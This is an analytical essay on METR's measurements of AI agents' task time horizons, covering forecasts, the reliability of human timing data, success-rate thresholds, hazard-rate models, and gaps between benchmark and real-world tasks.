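Cotra's predictions for 2026 are the most instructive because they included a range and Cotra revised them in public. On 14 January, the longest measured horizon was Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate they would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median prediction was higher, at 24 hours, because the trend might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

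Seven weeks later Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours with ten months of the year left, and Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra now guessed that the horizon on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Cotra also pointed out that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, projects outside the suite that would take a person weeks or months. These projects had unusually precise specifications, and Cotra thought agents had already passed 100 hours on work of that kind.

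A horizon of about 40 hours in late November lies between the two forecasts. It is at the 80th percentile of the January range, so Cotra was right that the median was too low. But it is less than half the March figure, and if the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would take nearly five more months to reach 100 hours.

Cotra's revised guess seems to have been too high because it started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Tenfold annual growth from that point gives about 75 hours by late November and almost 100 by the end of December, roughly what she guessed. The same growth from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes gives 48 hours a year later, close to what METR found. Either Opus 4.6's true horizon was shorter than 12 hours, which is well within its interval, or TH2 gives lower horizons than TH1.1 would have given for the same models.

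## Whether human time is a sound measure of difficulty

METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and that difficulty rises with human time in a regular way. If difficulty were unrelated to human time, an agent would do equally well on short and long tasks and would have no horizon to measure. If difficulty rose unevenly, agents would still have horizons, but doubling a horizon might take a large gain in ability at some lengths and a small one at others.

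Human completion time predicts models' success well on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models they tested, and the logarithm of human completion time accounted for 83% of the variation in these averages. That figure is high partly because the tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours. Human time is a much weaker guide among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, passed some two-hour tasks every time and failed others every time. Success also drops suddenly at around one minute, where METR's very short questions end and its full tasks begin, so the kind of task seems to matter as well as its length.

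*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to Project Euler, a collection of maths problems that people usually solve by writing programs. METR's curve fits the results well, though the horizons depend on which human times are used and on the mix of problems.

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of about 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth more than $1 million in total, gave a very different result. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, considered price a decent proxy for how long a job would take an engineer and could not explain the result.

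However, the price of a job doesn't depend only on how long it takes. A client may pay more because a job is urgent or because a bug is losing the business money, and neither makes the job harder. So SWE-Lancer may show only that price is a poor guide to hours, and hours could still be a good guide to difficulty. The result is still hard to dismiss, because clients paid for these jobs, whereas test designers wrote METR's tasks.

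Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases in which human time was only weakly related to AI success. METR found this for questions about videos, perhaps because a person has to watch a long video even when the question is easy. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found it across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. The assumption that human time measures difficulty has good support for software tasks like METR's, but a time horizon in another field needs its own evidence.

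### Newcomers and people who know the code

The time a task takes depends on who does it. METR's contractors are new to the project, and an experiment on METR's own code showed how much this matters. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (bugs and requests that METR's staff had to deal with anyway) and split one in two. They recorded how long the code's maintainers needed, then gave the issues to contractors and to agents running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work.

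They have both times for four of the issues:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file or folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Correct the weighting in a bootstrap | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 93 min |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Write simple comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

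The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would. They never completed the comment-writing issue in about 30 runs. o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes and a slope of 0.86, which implies an 85% chance of success on a five-minute task but only 32% on a 93-minute one. Repeated failure is much less surprising if the issue counts as a 93-minute task.

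The experiment was very small, and the contractor's solution to the bootstrap issue was not good enough for the maintainers to accept. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools and had to look up what they were, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones that handle large codebases better may no longer match contractors' times.

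Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the issues in the table, but that ratio may not apply to long tasks, so dividing horizons by it to get maintainer time could shrink them too much. It would cut GPT-6 Astra's horizon from a working week to between two and eight hours. Contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers on every issue, even though one issue took its maintainer four times as long as the others. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple. An extra 80 minutes is most of the time a newcomer spends on a small fix, but only about 3% of a 40-hour week. A week-long project probably requires more background than a small fix, so the real adjustment should be larger than 3%, though perhaps far smaller than the ratios in the table.

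If learning the code takes a fixed amount of time, including that time would also change the growth rate, because it makes up a larger share of short tasks. The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to open-source software, are for an engineer who has already had a few hours to learn the code. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from these estimates, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. They suspect that the estimates fall furthest below contractors' times on the easiest tasks, which would shorten the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones and make growth look faster. Horizons based on the times of people who know the code would therefore be shorter but might double sooner.

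How long a task takes also depends on the person's skill. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish METR's tasks faster than its contractors did. These engineers also know their own code, so a horizon measured in contractor time overstates how much of their work an agent could replace.

### How far off the human times are

Collecting human times is slow and expensive. For the original suite, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Kwa estimates that the human times would be about 25% higher if METR used ordinary averages instead of geometric means.

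METR leaves failed attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take people. On the longer tasks, which come from HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures can make hard tasks look short. Suppose two people finish a task in four and six hours, and three others give up after eight. METR would record 4.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, although most of the people who tried the task had not finished it after eight hours.

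Kwa and colleagues left failures out because some contractors lacked the right expertise and others gave up for no clear reason. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or move on to a task where they expected to earn more. When someone leaves a task after an hour because another pays better, that hour is weak evidence of how hard the first task was. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, but the right correction is probably smaller if many people quit for reasons unrelated to the task.

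Even successful attempts vary a lot. In METR's March 2026 review, Barry compared the times of different people who had completed the same task, and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true value. By the same calculation, averaging four successful attempts narrows this to a factor of about 1.6. Barry also compared researchers' estimates with later timings of the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four, so an estimate is less reliable than timing one person. Cotra points out that METR relies on estimates mainly for its long tasks.

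Random errors of this kind can make the recorded times of long tasks too high on average. TH1.1 has many more eight-hour tasks than 32-hour tasks, so a task recorded at 16 hours is more likely to be a shorter task with too high a time than a longer task with too low a time. Barry concluded that METR had probably overestimated the times of most of its longest tasks, and therefore the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

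The simpler of Barry's two corrections capped every task's length at eight hours, because several tasks really do take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't be the only reason for the long horizons.

For the other correction, called SIMEX, Barry added increasing amounts of random error to the human times, refitted the success curve each time and measured how the horizon changed. Extending that trend back to zero error gave an estimated horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, down from about 12 hours. Three other versions of the success curve gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so errors in the human times may explain much of the earlier disagreement between the curves.

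The size of this correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. Barry judged overall that noise might inflate the 50% horizons of frontier models enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but that any cut from zero to 60% was possible.

Models released before Opus 4.5 were hardly affected, so noise in the human times would make the most recent growth look too fast. At a four-month doubling time, the 36% cut for Opus 4.6 equals about two and a half months of progress. Dropping failed attempts, however, makes horizons look too short. If both corrections were right, they would nearly cancel for Opus 4.6, and the horizons of older models would rise.

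### Errors that could change the trend

Errors in human times affect the growth rate much less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 allowed for failed attempts, tasks that few people had completed, and estimated times for tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10%. The reanalysis gave a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the horizons, which is close to the spread Barry measured between people, where one standard deviation is a factor of 2.2.

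The untested possibility is still that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

Even a large difference in skill between the people who did the short tasks and those who did the long ones would change the long-run trend only modestly. On TH1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes and Opus 4.6 one of about 12 hours, a difference of seven and a half doublings. As a rough calculation, suppose the people who did the 12-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the four-minute tasks. At the slower group's pace, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 24 hours. That would make eight and a half doublings in the same period and shorten the doubling time by about 12%, so METR would have underestimated progress.

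The same error matters much more over a short period, because there are fewer doublings to spread it over. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, points out that most of the longer tasks in the original suite lacked timings. If METR systematically overestimated or underestimated how long those tasks take, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The problem is greater for TH2, which relies mostly on estimates.

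Timing people on the new tasks would help, but having four people each complete 16 week-long tasks would take 2,560 hours, slightly more than METR spent on all the timings for its original suite. If half of the attempts failed, the total would be much higher.

### From human time to difficulty for AI

METR's formula is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, which could be wrong even if the timings were perfect. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on the results from TH1.1.

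They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which AIs passed it. A task that only the strongest AIs pass is hard, even if people finish it quickly. At the same time, they estimated how difficulty depends on human time using a spline, a smooth curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. They required the curve never to fall, so longer tasks can't be easier on average. Individual tasks and families of tasks can still be harder or easier than the curve predicts.

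Over the full range, human time is a good guide to difficulty. The curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. METR's recordings suggest one possible reason. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two such tasks may have different human times mainly because one has longer instructions.

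In the flat range, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. An AI that passes half of all four-minute tasks will pass nearly half of 15-minute tasks, since they are hardly more difficult. A slight improvement brings it to 50% on the longer tasks and nearly quadruples its horizon. Above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily, quadrupling the horizon requires a much larger improvement.

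This doesn't badly distort METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI, on a scale where each added point multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. After rescaling, the scores of frontier AIs were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). They matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's formula draws a straight line through the flat part and uses an AI's results on tasks of every length, so its estimates don't jump when an AI crosses that range.

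METR's figures for models with horizons of a few minutes are therefore good measures of ability, though doubtful as task lengths. The flat part also explains less of the faster growth in 2024 than it first seems to. It would exaggerate growth in correctly estimated horizons, but METR's published horizons follow the ability scores closely, so the scores must also have risen faster in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

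An ability score is still only one way to measure the distance between models. It depends on the tasks in the suite, and the same increase in the odds of success can vary greatly in value. Lewis argues that on a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, going from no chance of success to a small one could matter more than any later improvement.

The relation between time and difficulty is also unknown beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line has to continue. If difficulty levels off for tasks that take weeks, horizons could grow very quickly with little gain in ability. If it rises more steeply, horizon growth could slow while AI keeps improving at the same pace.

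## How the required success rate changes the picture

GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. A gap of this size is normal, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Some work needs a success rate much higher than 80%, and nobody has measured horizons at those rates.

### What a 50% rate means for a user

An agent that passes half of all two-hour tasks might have an independent 50% chance on each attempt at any task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the first case, a user who makes three attempts at each task and can recognise a success will get 87.5% of them done. In the second, three attempts are no better than one.

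GPT-5 was in between. Near its horizon, it always solved about a third of tasks and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, one attempt per task would solve half of all the tasks, three attempts would solve 62.5%, and no number of attempts would solve more than two thirds.

Two runs on the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if each run were a coin flip. Other agents are similarly consistent, which is why Nguyen and Fithian found so many sets of repeated runs that were all passes or all fails. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, cited in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), calculated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this length is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be almost seven times shorter if an agent's runs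 on a task were independent and METR's success curve, with a slope of 0.86, applied to every task. So a 50% success rate reflects how many tasks suit an agent more than how erratic it is on any one of them.

### Why METR reports 50% and not 99%

METR made 50% its main threshold because that level is the easiest to estimate well. Passes and failures are equally common there, so the estimate draws on plenty of both. At a high success rate, the estimate depends on a handful of failures, so a single faulty task can change it a lot.

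The 80% horizon began as a check on whether the trend depended on the threshold, and Kwa, writing for METR, calls it "kind of an afterthought". METR doesn't estimate it separately, because the two parameters of its success curve determine the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons together. Kwa points out that when an agent improves on very hard tasks, near its 20% horizon, its 80% horizon can get shorter, because the extra successes flatten the curve. A more flexible curve would fix this, but Kwa says the suite has enough tasks to support only a couple more parameters.

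For a 99% horizon, Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. So many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. A perfect record on 300 tasks is therefore roughly the minimum needed to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. The tasks have to be diverse because 300 similar ones might not include the kind of problem the agent fails on.

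The tasks also have to be almost free of faults. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 2% of tasks, no agent can score above 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. Even people might struggle to reach 99%. In METR's March 2026 review, Barry mentions research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100.

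### Ord's half-life

Without measurements, any estimate of the 99% time horizon has to rely on an assumption about how success falls with task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the simplest one, that an agent's hazard rate stays constant throughout a task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far, which Ord measures in minutes of human work. The concept comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

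If the agent has the same chance q of getting through each minute, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is q multiplied by itself t times, or q^t. This has to equal 1/2 when t is the 50% horizon, T50, which gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with T50 as the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 120 minutes has about a 0.58% chance of failing in any given minute. It passes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, since doubling the length squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has an even chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

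Setting S(t) equal to a required rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

T_p = T50 × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of T50, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

Ord compared this curve with METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The curve would also explain why 50% and 80% horizons had grown at almost the same rate. If an agent's hazard rate halves every seven months, its half-life doubles in the same time, and so does every other horizon, because each is a fixed multiple of the half-life. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any step fails the task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

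The human contractors in METR's data didn't fit this pattern. They succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would mean a success rate of about 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the result might come from pooling people of different ability.

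### Evidence that the hazard falls

Ord withdrew the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. What changed Ord's mind was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall time scale and k sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every agent, clustering around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but k hardly changed over the years.

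The practical difference between the three curves is easiest to see for a single agent. All the figures below are for a 50% horizon of 120 minutes:

| | Constant hazard | METR's curve (slope 0.86) | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 24 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 18 minutes | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 34 seconds | 6 seconds |
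| 99.9% horizon | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 6% | 23% | 20% |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve are within a few percentage points of each other for tasks that take a person half an hour to eight hours, where much of the evidence about such an agent lies. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and in Barry's tests on held-out tasks the two did about equally well. At a 99% success rate, the Weibull horizon in the table is less than a fifth of METR's, and Ord, citing Hamilton's analysis, gives a ratio of one to twenty. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as the more plausible one in advance, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The shortest horizons in the range aren't meaningful, since no task takes a person a tenth of a second.

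Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower k, closer to that of humans, would produce this pattern, so Ord was puzzled that the model's estimated k was similar to that of other models. He suspected noise, since there is little data on any individual model.

### Why a falling curve may hide a constant hazard

Even if the Weibull curve fits perfectly, the hazard within a task might not fall, because METR's curve compares different tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length. Ord had noted this problem in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

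Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant hazard on each kind. Its half-life is four hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, so it will pass about 55% of one-hour tasks. With the same one-hour success rate and a single constant hazard for all tasks, it would pass 30% of two-hour tasks and 9% of four-hour tasks. It will actually pass 38% and 25%, because nearly all its successes on long tasks are on the easy kind. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard, even though the hazard stays constant throughout each task.

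Zhao proved in November 2026 that any METR success curve with a slope of 1 or less could come either from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from tasks on which the hazard rises. More data of the same kind can't show which is true, since both produce the same curve.

If we accept some assumptions, we can test whether the hazard is constant by running the same tasks repeatedly. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without a failure. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for the average over a mixture of them. We can therefore measure how often two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed, then find the task length at which single runs succeed equally often. If that length is two hours, the hazard is constant. A falling hazard makes it longer,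 because failure is less likely in the second hour of a task than in the first, and a rising hazard makes it shorter.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs. For the median frontier model on TH1.1, the matching length was about 86 minutes, which suggests a rising hazard. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval entirely within the range for a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the TH1.0 data, the intervals were entirely within the range for a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. This restriction matters because runs launched together may share a technical fault, which would make their results agree and look like evidence of a rising hazard.

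The result for TH1.1 is weaker. Nine of ten frontier models had intervals on the rising side in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. If difficulty for AI grows faster than human time across tasks, the results will look the same as if errors were building up within each task. Distinguishing the two explanations would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

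So Hamilton's fits don't refute Ord's original idea, and users don't yet have a good reason to trust an agent more because it has gotten far into a task without an obvious failure.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's published 80% time horizons are about ten times too long. This disputed point also depends on variation between tasks of the same length. Moss refitted METR's data with a model in which each task has its own difficulty, which varies around the average for its length.

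An "80% horizon" can then mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon, which matters more to a user with a new task, is the length at which the agent passes 80% of tasks picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because an easier task can raise an 80% chance by at most 20 points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. For example, suppose an agent has an 80% chance on the middle one of three tasks of the same length, and its odds are twelve times better on the easy one and twelve times worse on the hard one. Its chances are then 98%, 80% and 25%, which average 68%. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so the two horizons are the same.

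For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. For Opus 4.5, the typical horizon was about 110 minutes, the marginal one about 5 minutes, and METR's figure about 42 minutes.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition than to the typical one. METR fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, so the curve around one hour reflects both easy and hard one-hour tasks. Moss accepted that calling METR's figures typical had been wrong, but didn't agree that they were marginal either.

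A statistician who works with METR then reported that a similar model, also using the marginal definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician guessed that Moss had measured the spread of difficulty partly on tasks whose human times are only estimates. If someone estimates four hours for a task that takes one, the task will look surprisingly easy for its length, and the statistical model will count the error as variation in difficulty. Moss found this explanation plausible.

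Barry's March review allows a more direct check. The marginal success rate is the share of tasks of a given length that an agent passes, so we can estimate it from the results without modelling difficulty. One of Barry's methods, a local regression that follows the observed success rates, implies an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. That model came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, too soon for the horizon to have risen from five minutes. After Barry corrected for noise in the human times, five methods gave 80% horizons between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes.

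On METR's own tasks, Moss's claim looks wrong, and METR's 80% horizons are more likely to be too short than too long. Barry thought noise in the human times might justify raising the horizons by about 20%, with anything from zero to 50% possible. Moss's low figures could still be the better guide for a user who can only guess how long a task would take a person, because errors in the guess add to the variation the user will experience.

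### The delay between "sometimes" and "usually"

For takeoff, the main question is how long AI agents take to go from sometimes completing a certain kind of work to usually completing it. Kwa and colleagues estimated doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. If both horizons grow at the same pace, the 80% horizon stays a fixed number of doublings behind the 50% horizon.

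In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon a quarter as long. Ord calculated that 80% horizons would reach 59 minutes after two doublings, or 14 months. They got there slightly sooner, with Opus 4.5 reaching 42 minutes by November 2025 and Opus 4.6 passing an hour in February 2026. If 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons, the latest doubling time of 3.6 months puts the 80% horizon seven to nine months behind. At that rate, if an agent finishes half of its week-long tasks today, its successors would finish 80% of them within a year.

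The dispute over definitions matters less here than it seems to, because replacing the typical 80% horizon with the marginal one in Moss's forecasts delays a one-month horizon by only 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed trend. However, the agreement between the two doubling times is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

There is no trend in 99% horizons to extrapolate. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because those at 50% and 80% have done so. If so, and if doublings keep taking 3.6 months, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 22 months with a constant hazard, 28 months with METR's curve and 37 months with the Weibull curve. All three figures assume that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve. Training that made agents more consistent could shorten the delay. But if agents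 kept failing one task in fifty at every length, through carelessness or misread instructions, their 99% horizon would stay at zero however long their 50% horizon became.

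## How the choice of tasks and scoring changes the result

A time horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite and on what counts as completing one. On work unlike METR's software tasks, horizons can be ten or even a hundred times shorter. If those horizons double as fast as METR's, AI will reach a given horizon on this other work a fixed time after reaching it on METR's tasks. If they double more slowly, that delay will keep growing, and METR's chart will be a poor guide to when AI can do the other work.

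### Horizons outside software

The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. Where scores were available for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted its usual success curve, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Other benchmarks had only one overall percentage per model, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the curve's slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite and calculated the horizon that would produce the observed score.

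Assuming the wrong slope can badly distort the growth rate. Suppose a model scores 50% on a set of equally long tasks and its successor scores 80%. With a slope of 0.86, the horizon has grown fivefold, but with a slope twice as steep, it has little more than doubled. METR found this problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with an unusually steep slope. Using an assumed slope made horizons there appear to grow faster than they did when METR used the detailed scores.

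The results, as of 2025, were:

| Field | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest maths and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

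Time horizons in maths were among the fastest-growing, doubling about every three months on problems modelled on the AIME, an American contest. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. METR judged computer use to be that far behind software. Inaccurate mouse clicks were part of the problem. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of failures to them. But they may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the underlying structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it.

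Agents have since become much better at using computers. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, whose tasks took people a median of about 112 seconds. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are the agents' own times in a simulation, so they don't give a horizon. METR's comparison implies a computer-use horizon of about two minutes in March 2025. If that horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026.

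Time horizons can be misleading when task length is a bad measure of difficulty, as it is for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, a "horizon" of almost 17 hours. METR left such benchmarks out of its main analysis.

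These are all fields for which somebody has built a test. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on similar ones. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. For the automation of AI research, the skills in which AI improves most slowly may matter most, because people will still have to supply any that AI lacks.

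### Messier tasks

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, giving a task one point for each feature it had. They asked, for example, whether a task came from real life, whether a mistake could be irreversible, and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Other features included the need to seek out missing information, the need to coordinate with others in real time, and scoring that a program can't do alone. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

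Agents did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, they found that agents had improved at a similar pace on both.

Because models succeed less often on the messier half of the tasks, some critics of the chart argue that METR should take its headline horizon from that half, which they consider closer to real work. METR replies that models have improved at a similar pace on both halves, so horizons on the messier half would be shorter but would show no sign of slower growth or a plateau. If messiness made every horizon eight times shorter, for example, models would reach a given horizon three doublings later, or 11 months at the latest pace.

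The critics are right that the headline horizon is too long for messy work, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. Its answer that horizons grow at a similar rate on messier tasks is less secure. The average score is 3.2, so even in the messier half, most tasks must lack most of the 16 features. Similar growth on tasks that score 2 and 5 is weak evidence about tasks that score 12. METR wrote in its 2025 comparison that it didn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was, or whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

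In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Naam gives an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

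The extrapolated figure probably makes the gap look too large. It comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, rather than from runs on METR's tasks. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. An 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter, which would put Astra's at 7 to 10 hours. That is still 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

On METR's suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. By this comparison, the horizon on real work at OpenAI was roughly a year and a half behind the horizon on METR's tasks. Naam argues that this lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If the lag kept growing, METR's answer to its critics would fail. But four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle this,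 and Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible, which would lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one.

### When people judge the work

Part of the gap between tests and real work comes from the scoring. A program can check whether code produces the right output, but a colleague also cares whether the code is readable, tested and consistent with the rest of the project.

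METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two kinds of judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written. Eighteen tasks are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens.

In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) asked project maintainers whether they would accept code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. According to the news site The Decoder, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

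Halving an agent's success rate shortens its time horizon by much more than half. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, an agent would have to pass the tests every time to reach a 50% success rate, so its 50% horizon would be close to zero. The effect would be smaller if rejections were rarer on short tasks, as seems likely. In either case, a single correction factor can't convert METR's published horizons into horizons for code that maintainers would accept.

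METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, because they got only one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. The agents came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, so newer ones may have a lower rejection rate.

Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that the tests in open-source projects often check for one specific change, so they can reject a different solution that works equally well. This lowers measured success, so the two kinds of error may partly cancel out on some benchmarks. Neither study gives the size of either error for METR's own tasks.

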